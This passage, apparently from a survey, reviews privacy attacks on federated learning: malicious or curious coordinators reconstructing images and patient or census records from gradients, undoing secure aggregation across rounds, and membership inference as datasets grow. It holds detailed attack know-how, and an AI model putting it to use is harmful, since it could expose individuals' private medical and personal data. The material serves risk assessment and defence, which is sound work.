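A malicious coordinator can choose parameters in advance that separate the records. In an early version of this attack, *Robbing the Fed* (2022), the coordinator inserts an extra layer at the front of the network. Each unit in this layer responds to images brighter than a cut-off. If only one image falls between two neighbouring cut-offs, subtracting one unit's gradient from the other's isolates that image. With 1,000 such units in front of ResNet-18, the attack recovered 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs exactly from one gradient of the whole batch.

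A site could easily notice an extra layer, so *ARES* keeps the agreed architecture and changes only the parameters, which sites expect to differ in every round. In a convolutional network, the coordinator uses a fully connected layer near the end to separate the records. It recovers the features that reach that layer and then has to turn them back into images.

To make that easier, the coordinator fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input on nearly unchanged. The attacker also uses the fact that a few frequencies can describe most of a photograph, as in JPEG compression. Among images that would produce the recovered features, the attack looks for one that a few frequencies can mostly describe.

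*ARES* reconstructed photographs of skin lesions from the gradients of a four-layer convolutional network, using one gradient per batch. Its average PSNR was 120.9 dB for batches of 32, 70.0 dB for batches of 64 and 37.7 dB for batches of 256. The best honest-but-curious attack in the comparison reached 15.3 dB for batches of 32 and 22.2 dB for batches of 64, and recovered nothing recognisable from batches of 256.

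The averages for large batches are hard to interpret. An average of 37.7 dB could mean that every image has pixel errors of about 1.3 percent, or that a quarter of the images are almost perfect and the rest are useless. The second case would be much worse for the people in that quarter.

Secure aggregation does not always stop this attack. In a test with ten sites, the coordinator gave each site a model with different active parts, which kept the sites' contributions separate in the sum. The reconstructed images averaged 51.9 dB, even though the sum covered 640 images. Sites could detect this trick by checking whether they had all received the same model. Adding noise was more effective. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=10$, reconstruction quality for ImageNet batches of 32 fell to about 20 dB, but stronger noise greatly reduced the trained network's accuracy.

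A malicious coordinator can also make the peeling attack more effective. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjust the first layer's intercepts so that some units respond to one record, others to two or three, and a few to many more. Each recovered record is then likely to expose another. With 1,000 units and one gradient, this recovered 98 percent of an ImageNet batch of 300 without any outside data. If the coordinator also had a sample of similar records, it could recover complete batches of 512 motion-sensor records, while the honest-but-curious version recovered less than half of a batch of 128.

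### Checking a reconstructed table row

A false row in a table is much harder to spot than a garbled photograph. In *No More Guessing*, Diana and colleagues ran the earlier attack from *Cutting Through Privacy* on 2,048 census records. After four rounds, the attack had recovered nearly 1,000 records correctly but had also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

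Vero and colleagues had earlier checked reconstructed values by repeating an optimization-based attack 10 to 30 times and trusting the values that varied least between runs. This is slow, and values that agree across runs can still be wrong. Diana and colleagues instead designed an attack that lets the attacker prove when it has isolated a record.

The malicious coordinator gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different intercept. Each unit then responds to records whose weighted sum of features is above some cut-off. The coordinator also chooses the later layers so that none of their ReLUs switch off. After suitable scaling, a record then makes the same contribution to every first-layer unit it activates. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring units leaves only the records between their cut-offs,

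$$s=\sum_j \beta_jx_j ,$$

where $\beta_j$ depends on the model's prediction error for record $j$.

In the next round, the coordinator adds cut-offs inside that slice and changes the last layer's weights at random. This changes the prediction errors and the $\beta_j$. If every smaller slice now contains at most one record, the attacker can rebuild the old $s$ by scaling and adding the new ones. If two records still share a slice, they are now mixed in different proportions, and the attacker almost certainly cannot rebuild the old $s$.

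For example, suppose a slice contains two patients, one aged 40 with a blood pressure of 120 and one aged 70 with a blood pressure of 150. In the first round both have $\beta=1$, so $s$ is (110, 270). In the second round, the older patient's $\beta$ is 2. If the patients are still in the same slice, the coordinator gets (180, 420). This is not a multiple of (110, 270), so the slice must contain more than one patient. If a new cut-off has separated them, the coordinator gets (40, 120) and (140, 300). The first plus half the second equals the first-round sum, (110, 270), so each slice must contain one patient.

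The intercept gradients give each $\beta_j$, and dividing by $\beta_j$ gives the record. The attacker then recovers the outcome by finding the value that explains the prediction error. The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, so a slice cannot contain more records than features. It also assumes exact arithmetic. On the motion-sensor data, numerical errors prevented the attack from recovering every record even in 64-bit precision.

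On the census data, each site took one gradient step per round using all 2,048 of its records. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units. The attack recovered every record, including each person's income, in 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. It produced no false records. The earlier attack needed 20 rounds even when Diana and colleagues gave it the ideal setting for that dataset. With a less favourable setting, about 8 percent of its reconstructions were still false.

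A batch of 2,048 therefore offered no protection against a coordinator that could choose the parameters for 11 rounds. The network was also a common type for tabular data. But a simple check at the site would catch a first layer whose units all have identical weights.

### Updates after many local steps

So far, the attacker has had the gradient from one step. In FedAvg, a site takes many steps and returns only its final parameters. If it takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, moving from $w_0$ to $w_T$, the coordinator can compute the average gradient along the way:

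$$\frac{w_0-w_T}{\eta T}=\frac1T\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} g_\tau(w_\tau).$$

The coordinator doesn't see the intermediate parameters $w_1,\dots,w_{T-1}$ or know which records were in each batch. If the coordinator treats the average as a gradient at $w_0$, even the gradient computed from the true photographs will not match it exactly.

One solution is to replay the site's training on dummy images and adjust them until the simulated update matches the real one. Guo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with an unaltered ResNet-18. When the honest-but-curious attacker knew the site's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, the reconstructed images reached only 11.5 to 15.2 dB. When the attacker treated the update as a single gradient, they reached 10.5 to 11.6 dB.

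Guo and colleagues concluded that FedAvg itself resists optimization-based attacks. However, extra local passes through the data made little difference to the attacker who knew the settings. With batches of 16, reconstruction quality was 14.5 dB after one pass, 15.2 dB after two and 14.9 dB after five. The reconstructions were poor throughout, so they don't show that adding local passes makes a site safer.

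Replaying every step is also slow. An earlier shortcut matches the update to the gradient at one point on the straight line between $w_0$ and $w_T$. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues) uses two points and lets them move off the line, with a penalty for moving far.

Two points can give the attacker a better estimate of the average gradient than the midpoint alone. For example, suppose the gradient at $w$ is $w^2$, and the site computes it at $w=0$ and $w=2$. The average gradient is 2, but the gradient at the midpoint, $w=1$, is 1. An attacker who averages the gradients at two points on either side of the midpoint can get the correct average without knowing the path between them.

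Xia and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious attacker who knows the labels and the training settings but not the order of the batches. In their standard CIFAR-100 test, the new method improved on the one-point method by 4.65 dB for the same number of gradient calculations, cutting the squared error by about two-thirds. Multi-step attacks therefore work better and need less computation, but a relative gain does not show that the reconstructed images are good enough to identify anyone.

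Analytic attacks have produced stronger results. The local step counts below follow from the number of records, the batch size and the number of passes.

| Attack | Attacker | Network | Records at site | Batch size | Passes | Local steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR++* | Honest-but-curious, model unaltered | Three hidden layers of 200 units | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 75% of image sets recovered |
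| *SPEAR++* | Honest-but-curious, model unaltered | Three hidden layers of 4,000 units | 150 | 30 | 15 | 75 | 92% of image sets recovered |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious, parameters altered | Hidden layer of 1,000 units attacked | 1,024 | 512 | 1 | 2 | 804 correct records, 182 false |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious, parameters altered | Hidden layer of 1,000 units attacked | 1,024 | 512 | 5 | 10 | 547 correct, 138 false |
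| Diana and colleagues | Malicious, parameters altered | Hidden layer of 1,000 units attacked | 1,024 | 128 | 5 | 40 | 259 correct, 27 false |

For these tests, *SPEAR++* lowered its standard for success from 90 dB to 25 dB, which corresponds to pixel errors of about 6 percent. The average quality was still above 60 dB in both rows. An honest-but-curious coordinator could therefore recover most sets of 150 photographs after 75 local steps if the network began with a wide, fully connected layer.

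Local training did more to hinder Diana and colleagues' attack. Over 30 rounds, going from one pass to five with batches of 128 reduced the number of correctly recovered records from 560 to 259. The certificate also no longer guaranteed that a recovered record was real, because parameter changes during training can look like records. Even so, about nine in ten of the records recovered after 40 steps were real.

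The learning rate in that test was only 0.0001. Forty such steps move the parameters about as far as one step at 0.004, so each gradient is computed at nearly the same parameter values. The attack might do much worse against a site that uses a higher learning rate. *SPEAR++* used a rate of 0.01.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some gradient inversion attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) tested updates from networks whose batch-normalization statistics changed during training, as they normally would. It concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk, because common batch sizes and numbers of local steps usually made it very difficult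 to recover any images.

Du and colleagues made this argument most fully at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They ranked attacks by what the attacker needs. The gradient, the model, the number of records and general facts such as the smoothness of photographs are the easiest to obtain. The data's distribution, the site's training settings and its batch-normalization statistics are harder. They put malicious changes to the model last, because sites could detect them. Du and colleagues called the attacks "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They proved that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps increases. They also found that attacks worked only early in training and that simple processing of the gradients, such as rounding them to fewer bits, could defeat them.

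Guo and colleagues compared the three families of attack and reached a similar conclusion. They considered optimization-based attacks the most practical but found their results poor. Generative attacks depended on too many special conditions. Analytic attacks worked well but required a malicious coordinator, whose changes sites could detect. They advised sites to use large batches and several local steps, and to check every model they receive.

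Newer results contradict part of this argument. *SPEAR++* recovered batches of 150, and the peeling attack recovered about 121 of 128 photographs. Neither changed the model, so a check on the incoming parameters would not detect them. Du and colleagues had written that an honest-but-curious coordinator could use analytic methods to recover only a single image, and only from a shallow network. The *SPEAR++* results after 75 local steps also show that many steps don't always protect a site.

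Attacks work best early in training, and the coordinator sees those rounds whenever a network starts from random weights. The peeling attack's dependence on random weights is therefore a limitation mainly when sites start from a pretrained model.

In FedAvg, the coordinator will often know the site's batch size, learning rate and number of passes, because these settings are part of the shared procedure. The coordinator may have chosen them itself.

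Adding a small amount of noise to updates may not stop an attack. *SPEAR++* still recovered 75 percent of batches of 20 records after the site limited each record's gradient to length 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Replacing one record could change the average gradient by up to 0.2, or 2,000 times that standard deviation, so the noise provided no meaningful differential privacy. The result is therefore not evidence that noise with a useful privacy guarantee would fail.

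Most of the remaining disagreement stems from differences in network architecture. Guo and colleagues tested the honest-but-curious attacker mainly on convolutional image classifiers, where the newer analytic attacks do not recover the original images. Their results are good evidence that a hospital training a deep convolutional network on scans, with large batches, faces a limited risk from a coordinator that follows the protocol. They are much weaker evidence about a hospital that trains a fully connected network on a table of patient records, because analytic attacks exploit fully connected layers. The evidence for those attacks is also limited, since the sensor records in the peeling tests had 561 features, far more than a typical clinical table, and *SPEAR++* cannot handle batches larger than the number of features.

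Sites can also fine-tune a large trained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so the coordinator receives far fewer numbers. Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers, a type of image model that processes a picture in patches, after adapting them in this way. Their honest-but-curious coordinator matched gradients by adjusting the parameters of an image generator. The attack gave relatively good reconstructions of low-resolution images but failed on full-sized ImageNet photographs. Smaller models leaked less, possibly because their added matrices are smaller, so the coordinator receives fewer numbers about each batch.

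## Experiments: attackers who see several rounds

Most attacks on neural networks reconstruct records from a single update, but a coordinator receives updates in every round and can keep them all. Researchers have tested whether using all the updates gives better reconstructions than using one, and whether it lets a coordinator bypass secure aggregation.

### One reconstruction that fits many gradients

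Li, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization*, extended gradient matching to several rounds. Their honest-but-curious coordinator has gradients $g_1,\dots,g_T$ that a site computed from the same batch at different iterates $w_1,\dots,w_T$. After working out the labels, it looks for one set of dummy records $x'$ that fits all the gradients:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,\big\lVert\nabla L(w_t,x')-g_t\big\rVert^2 ,$$

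where $\alpha_t$ is the weight given to round $t$.

Extra rounds give the attacker more equations. LeNet, a small image network, has about 50,000 parameters, while a batch of 128 small colour photographs contains 393,216 values, so one gradient has far too few entries to determine the batch. Ten gradients have about 500,000 entries, although some of those repeat others. Extra rounds can also help when one gradient has enough entries, because the attacker's search often gets stuck on a wrong image that matches one gradient fairly well. That image is less likely to match the gradients from other rounds.

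Some gradients make the reconstruction worse. In one test, ordinary gradient matching started from random noise at 10 dB and reached 18 dB on an untrained network. On a network trained for 40 epochs, it ended at 8 dB, worse than the starting noise. The attack therefore makes a separate copy of the dummy images for each round, adjusts each copy to match that round's gradient, and combines the copies by taking the median of every pixel. It then repeats the process from the combined images. If a pixel's brightness in five copies is 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.05 and 0.02, the median is 0.49, while the mean is 0.32. This works as long as fewer than half the rounds are misleading.

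To check that the improvement came from the extra rounds, Li and colleagues also combined several reconstructions from the same gradient. These are the results in decibels:

| Batch size | One reconstruction from one gradient | Several reconstructions from one gradient, combined | Reconstructions from several gradients, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 24.9 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
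| 16 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 19.4 |

For batches of eight, using several gradients cut the typical pixel error from about 22 percent of the brightness range to 8 percent. On Reuters news texts, the attack recovered 31 percent of the words from one gradient, 41 percent from five and 61 percent from ten, using batches of eight and a network with three convolutional layers. When sites withheld part of each gradient by setting 40 percent of its entries to zero, the attack's reconstructions scored above 0.7 on a structural similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, while those from single-gradient attacks scored below 0.2.

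The attack's main weakness is that every gradient it combines must come from the same set of records. The coordinator finds such gradients by grouping those with the same labels and then comparing their directions. In a test with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and five epochs, this method sorted every group correctly when there were 100 classes. With only ten classes and batches of 16, it was right 76 percent of the time, because different batches more often had the same labels.

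These tests depend on the same batches recurring, but many training programs shuffle the data before every epoch. A site with 100 records has about 186 billion possible batches of eight, so with shuffling it would almost never repeat one. Li and colleagues describe the batches as random samples, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that needs ten gradients from one batch.

A site that uses all its records in every update has no such protection. IRLS works this way, and so does neural network training when the local dataset fits in one batch. The coordinator then knows that every gradient comes from the same records, so it has nothing to match up. This makes small sites the most natural targets for this attack.

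Selecting only some of the sites in each round offers little protection if batches recur. In a simulation with 20 sites, reconstruction quality fell only from 24.4 to 21.8 dB when the coordinator selected a tenth of the sites per round instead of all 20. The coordinator still collected its ten gradients, but over a longer period.

Li and colleagues studied FedSGD. In FedAvg, more local steps make the attack harder, unlike more rounds, which give the attacker more gradients. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that this is because the mismatch between the update and a single gradient grows with the number of steps.

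An attacker doesn't always need extra rounds either, as the single-gradient peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi shows.

### Making up for parameters the attacker cannot see

*Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MGradInv, an attack on recommendation systems that keep each user's hidden vector private. Without that vector, the attacker has too little information to tell which of many possible reconstructions is right. MGradInv compensates by requiring the reconstruction to fit gradients from several training steps, which reduced the errors. This still clearly helped when the gradients were as much as 230 steps apart, so an attacker who misses many updates can still benefit.

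The earlier matrix factorization example helps explain why a gap between rounds need not matter. One round leaves only the length of a user's vector unknown, so two rounds far apart leave two unknown lengths. If the user's ratings have not changed, each film must have the same rating in both rounds. This gives one equation per film, so two films give as many equations as unknowns. The attack again depends on the underlying data staying the same, but people rarely change their old ratings.

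### Undoing secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides a site's update within the sum for one round, but a coordinator can compare sums from different rounds. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 4. When all three take part, the coordinator sees a total of 17. In the next round, C is offline and A and B send the same updates, so the total is 13. The coordinator subtracts 13 from 17 and learns that C's update was 4. The same subtraction works for every entry of a longer update.

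*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses an example of this kind and notes that the attack requires the other sites' updates to stay nearly the same. If A and B had sent 5.2 and 8.1 in the second round, the coordinator would have got 3.7 instead of 4. Updates change little when the fit is nearly finished, or when a malicious coordinator sends out the same parameters twice. IRLS converges within a few rounds, so if a hospital drops out of the last round, the difference between the last two sums may be very close to that hospital's gradient and Hessian.

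The coordinator can recover each hospital's update even if all three never take part in the same round. If A and B take part in one round, A and C in another, and B and C in a third, the totals are 13, 9 and 12. Half their sum is 17, the total for all three hospitals, and subtracting each round's total from 17 gives the update of the hospital absent from that round.

In federated learning, the coordinator usually selects a random group of sites in each round, which produces many different sums. A proof by So and colleagues shows that if the coordinator selects a fixed fraction of $N$ sites each time and the sites' updates do not change, it can almost certainly recover every update after $N$ rounds. The chance that it fails shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. But in a hospital network where every site takes part in every round, all the sums cover the same sites, so subtracting one sum from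 another cannot separate the sites' updates.

### When the coordinator does not know who took part

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a coordinator can use the summed updates, along with counts of how often each person took part, to work out who took part in which round. Companies that train models on people's phones may collect such counts to check that training is not draining the batteries.

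Write the sums as $G = PU$, where each row of $U$ is one site's update and each row of $P$ shows who took part in one round, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Each column of $P$ is then one site's attendance record. Suppose A, B and C take part in the three pairs above and then all together, so the totals are 13, 9, 12 and 17. The first three totals add up to twice the fourth. With long updates, the coordinator sees the same relation in every entry, so each site's attendance must satisfy it too. Only three patterns of zeros and ones do, apart from never attending:

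- present, present, absent, present
- present, absent, present, present
- absent, present, present, present

These are the attendance records of A, B and C. If the coordinator also knows that A trained twice in the first two rounds, it can tell that the first record is A's. It can then solve for the updates.

With more sites, the counts also make the search much faster. Lam and colleagues tested this on random numbers, with a tenth of the sites taking part in each round and participation counts for every ten rounds. For 256, 512 and 1,024 sites, they recovered every attendance record when they had twice as many rounds as sites, but not when they had only as many rounds as sites. The attacker needs more rounds if more sites take part in each one. With 256 sites and 512 rounds, the attack recovered 73 percent of the records when a fifth of the sites took part each time and none when two-fifths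 did.

In the main experiments, the coordinator kept the model fixed so that each site's updates stayed similar. The attack then worked in nearly every test, even when sites made dozens of passes through their data before replying. It was much less reliable for an honest-but-curious coordinator, because the sites' updates changed as the model learned. In a test with 100 sites and 200 rounds, the number of local steps largely determined the result:

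| Local steps per round | Attendance records recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 to 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 30 to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

The learning rate in this test was 0.001. At 0.01, the attack usually failed even with little local training, so sites that change their parameters substantially in each round are fairly well protected from an honest-but-curious coordinator.

Attackers can reconstruct training data much more accurately if they separate the sites' updates. In a test where each site held one photograph, an attacker with a single site's update reached 36.5 dB. With the sum of two updates, the best reconstruction was 18.8 dB, and with the sum of 32 it was 6.1 dB. Successfully separating the updates brings the attacker back to 36.5 dB and reveals whose photograph it is.

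A coordinator of a hospital network normally knows which hospitals took part, so it can skip the hardest part of the attack. It also needs fewer different sums, because there are fewer hospitals. In a regression it sees few rounds, since a fit may end after six, but it sees more if the network refits the model every month.

### Keeping sites together

So and colleagues prevent this kind of separation by dividing the sites into fixed groups of $T$, where each group takes part in a round as a whole or not at all. With eight sites in four pairs and two pairs per round, there are six possible combinations, instead of the 70 available if the coordinator could choose any four sites. The coordinator cannot separate the two members of a pair, however many rounds it sees. So and colleagues also proved that any selection rule with this guarantee must use fixed groups.

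The drawback is that one missing site keeps its whole group out. Suppose the coordinator wants 12 of 120 sites in each round, and each site is unavailable 30 percent of the time. With fixed groups of 12, the coordinator would have to skip about 87 percent of rounds because all ten groups would be incomplete. With groups of three, it would almost always find the four complete groups it needs. In tests on CIFAR-10 with evenly mixed data, groups of three, four or six gave about the same accuracy as random selection, while groups of 12 gave the lowest.

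The guarantee protects each site's update, not each patient's record. If three clinics with ten patients each form a group, the coordinator may still learn sums over only 30 patients. If exactly one of those patients died, the sums from the first round of IRLS would expose that patient's record, as they would at a single site.

### How leakage changes during training

Two studies from 2021 found that individual gradients leak most early in training. The total leakage would grow in proportion to the number of rounds only if every round leaked the same amount of new information.

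Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year (*A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, 2021). They used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between a batch of three records and its gradient. The estimate was highest in the first epoch, then fell and levelled off. They explain that the early model predicts badly, so its errors reveal a lot about the data. Gradients also leaked more when the two outcomes were less evenly balanced.

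The evidence that this measure reflects how well real attacks work is weaker. Liu and colleagues ran a reconstruction attack five times and defined its error as the variance between the results, so five runs that agreed on the wrong record would have counted as a success.

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, measured how much a gradient improved known attacks' chances of success. They tested a small convolutional network at different points between epochs 1 and 100. Leakage useful for reconstructing images fell during roughly the first 10 epochs, and leakage useful for inferring attributes fell during the first 20. Both then changed very little. Mo and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients stopped shrinking much, and expect that much longer training could change the result.

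In Li and colleagues' tests, the average size of LeNet's gradients fell about ninefold in the first ten epochs and about a hundredfold by epoch 100. Deng and colleagues found that their attack worked best early in training and weakened as the model converged.

However, early gradients are not always easy to invert. Zhu, Yang and colleagues report in *Cracking Federated Privacy* (USENIX Security 2026) that existing attacks struggle with differences in how networks are initialized, mainly because these differences change how many entries of the gradient are zero.

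### Leakage per round and in total

Liu and colleagues and Mo and colleagues measured each gradient on its own. For an attacker who keeps every gradient, the total information about the records $X$ after $T$ rounds is

$$I(X;G_1,\dots,G_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X;G_t\mid G_1,\dots,G_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is what one round adds to what the attacker already knew. No term can be negative, so the total never falls, even when later gradients leak less than earlier ones.

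A gradient's leakage on its own, $I(X;G_t)$, can be more or less than what it adds to the leakage from earlier gradients. If a regression has converged and a site sends the same gradient twice, each copy leaks the same amount on its own, but the second adds nothing. If a site reuses a secret mask, the second gradient can add more than it leaks on its own, because either masked gradient may reveal almost nothing without the other.

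We therefore can't tell from a levelling-off in leakage per round whether the total is still growing. Elkordy and colleagues measured roughly linear growth, but this may not apply everywhere. Their sites drew random batches, so later rounds could include records that earlier ones had missed. A site that uses the same records every round may run out of new information to leak much sooner, as in linear regression.

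An attack can still get worse with more rounds, because it may use the extra information badly. When Li and colleagues combined reconstructions by taking the mean instead of the median, misleading gradients spoiled the result. Even with the median, the attack recovered one Reuters text perfectly from one gradient and from five, but got a word wrong when it used ten.

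## Experiments: leakage at different dataset sizes

Researchers test how much protection extra records give by training the same kind of model on datasets of different sizes and attacking each one. Almost all of these experiments measure membership inference (whether a known record was in the training data). Of the experiments described here, only the last ones, on genetic data, recover whole columns of unknown values.

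Membership inference is easier than reconstruction, because anyone who can reconstruct a training record also knows that it was in the data. An attack that succeeds at membership inference may still be unable to reconstruct any records. Most of the attackers in these tests have only the finished model or its predictions, so they see less than a coordinator does.

### Early measurements

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, on up to 30,000 photographs. They tested several attacks on an equal mix of training images and new ones, and defined an attack's advantage as its accuracy minus one half. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 30,000 images, the best attack's advantage fell from 0.317 to 0.194 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.130 to 0.084 on CIFAR-10. These are the same results as accuracies:

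| Dataset | Training images | Images per class (approximate) | Accuracy of best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 300 | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 58.4% |

With 10,000 images, the attack did much better on 100 classes than on ten. The number of images per class may therefore matter more than the total, although CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, and networks overfit more on it.

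Overfitting explains much of the leakage. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the classifier labels it correctly. In the main tests on CIFAR-100, classifiers trained on 10,000 images correctly labeled about 98 percent of those images and 37 percent of new ones, so this attack was right about 81 percent of the time. More training data usually narrows this gap, which makes the attack less accurate.

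*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (Hu and Pang, 2023) attacked models that generate images by gradually removing noise. Such a model removes noise more accurately from images it was trained on. With a model trained on 1,000 photographs of faces, one attack identified every training image and wrongly flagged none of 1,000 other face photographs. The attacks weakened as the training set grew. But every model trained for 500,000 steps, so a model with ten times as many images was trained on each one a tenth as often. The attacks may have weakened because there were more images, because each was repeated less often, or both.

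*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Farokhi and Kaafar, 2020) proves that the average information a model reveals about whether a record was in its training data tends to zero as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the loss has a single best set of parameters and that the computer rounds the fitted parameters to a finite set of values. Under these assumptions, a large enough dataset almost always yields the same rounded parameters, whichever records it contains.

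The theorem gives no rate, so a hospital cannot use it to determine whether 1,000 patients are enough or a billion are needed. It also doesn't show that every increase in dataset size reduces leakage. And neural networks rarely have a single best set of parameters, since swapping two units in a hidden layer changes the parameters but not the predictions.

### A power law in examples per class

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured the rate for image classifiers. Their main attack was the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in which the attacker knows how the owner trained the model and can get similar data. It works as follows:

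1. Train many "shadow" models on random samples of the data, so that about half of them include the target record.
2. Put the record through each shadow model and note how confident the model is in the correct label.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the results from models that trained on the record, and another to the rest.
4. Put the record through the model under attack and check which distribution explains the result better.

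To build the models they attacked, Tobaben and colleagues took a large image network already trained on public photographs, kept it fixed, and trained only a new last layer on the sensitive images. This amounts to a logistic regression with several classes on the network's features, so these tests are closer to a hospital's regression than most experiments on neural networks are.

They measured success by how far the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of training records the attacker identifies, exceeds the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of other records the attacker wrongly picks. If $S$ is the number of training examples in each class, the results followed a power law:

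$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\approx c\,S^{-\beta}.$$

At the higher false-positive rates, $\beta$ was about 0.5, so halving the attacker's lead takes four times as many examples per class. Adding classes made the attack more successful, though this trend was less clear. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a formula based only on the numbers of classes and examples explained 93 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the attacker's lead. It also predicted the results fairly well for a different pretrained network, but it underestimated leakage from networks trained from scratch, perhaps because all of their parameters are learned from the sensitive data.

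The exponent of one half also follows from a simplified model. Suppose that the records in a class scatter around a true centre $m$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The classifier averages the $S$ training records to estimate the centre, and scores a record $x$ by its inner product with that average. Including $x$ in the training data changes its own score by about $\langle x, x-m\rangle/S$. The attacker doesn't know the other records, and their random variation changes the score by about $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x/S}$. The first quantity divided by the second shrinks as $1/\sqrt S$, and for large $S$

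$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt S}\cdot\frac{|\langle x,x-m\rangle|}{\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}}\cdot\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off $z$ that gives the chosen false-positive rate.

A clinic's mean age shows the same effect. Suppose ages in the population average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and an attacker wants to know whether a 70-year-old neighbour is a patient. At a clinic with 100 patients, the neighbour would raise the mean by about 0.2 years, but the random mix of other patients typically moves it by 2 years. An attacker who accepts a 10 percent false alarm rate would correctly identify the neighbour as a patient 11.9 percent of the time. With 10,000 patients, the neighbour's effect is 0.002 years and the random variation 0.2 years, so the attacker's success rate would fall to 10.2 percent.

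This protection depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the other records. Balle and colleagues' attacker knows all of them, so does not face this random variation. Tobaben and colleagues also caution that the power law may fail against an attacker who knows some of the other training records.

### The most exposed records

The power law describes an average over records. To look at individual records, Tobaben and colleagues used Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in two classes. They trained 257 models and attacked each one using the other 256, which gave a separate true-positive rate for every image. Most high quantiles of exposure fell at about the same rate as the average, with exponents of 0.48 to 0.57. For the most exposed image, the exponent was only 0.27, so halving the attacker's lead takes 13 times as many images.

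They then calculated how many images each class would need before the attack did no better than differential privacy would allow. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, for example, $\varepsilon=1$ allows a true-positive rate of about 27 percent and $\varepsilon=0.25$ allows about 13 percent. These are the numbers of images per class:

| ε | Average record, 10% false positives | Average record, 0.1% false positives | Most exposed record, 10% false positives |
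|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

Protecting the most exposed person at $\varepsilon=0.25$ would therefore take a dataset of 11 billion people, which is more than there are on Earth.

The figures in the last column are extrapolations and may be too high. With at least 32,768 images per class, the exponent for the most exposed image rose to 0.35, so the decline may speed up as datasets grow. Each image was also in only about half of the 257 models, so the estimates are rough, and the highest of many thousands of rough estimates is likely to be too high by chance. But a bigger dataset is more likely to contain someone very unusual, which could slow the decline.

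Protecting even an average record takes tens of thousands of images per class when the attacker must keep false positives low. A hospital that reached these numbers would still not have differential privacy, because each number applies only to this attack at one false-positive rate.

### Patients from small groups

Some patients remain exposed even in very large datasets. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested diagnostic models on seven medical datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and measured how well an attacker could identify each record from the models' predictions.

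The measure of attack success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model trained on a record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But every dataset had a few patients whom the attacker could identify much more reliably, in some cases almost perfectly.

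Patients from small groups appeared more often than expected among the most exposed 1 percent of records. In the emergency-department data, which cover about 201,000 patients, people insured through Medicaid (the American public programme for people with low incomes) appeared 126 percent more often than in the whole dataset, Black patients 31 percent more often, and patients with cancer 18 percent more often. In the mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models classified breast density and never received the tumour findings.

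Across all the comparisons, most groups that were heavily over-represented among the most exposed records made up less than 20 percent of their dataset. But group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, so belonging to a small group doesn't determine a patient's risk. The groups can also differ in ways other than size, and Knolle and colleagues note that differences in breast density probably distort their racial comparisons of mammograms.

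These experiments did not vary the number of patients, so they don't show how much a larger dataset would reduce a patient's risk. But together with the findings on classes, they suggest that a hospital should count similar patients, not just the total, as in the earlier example of the rare disease.

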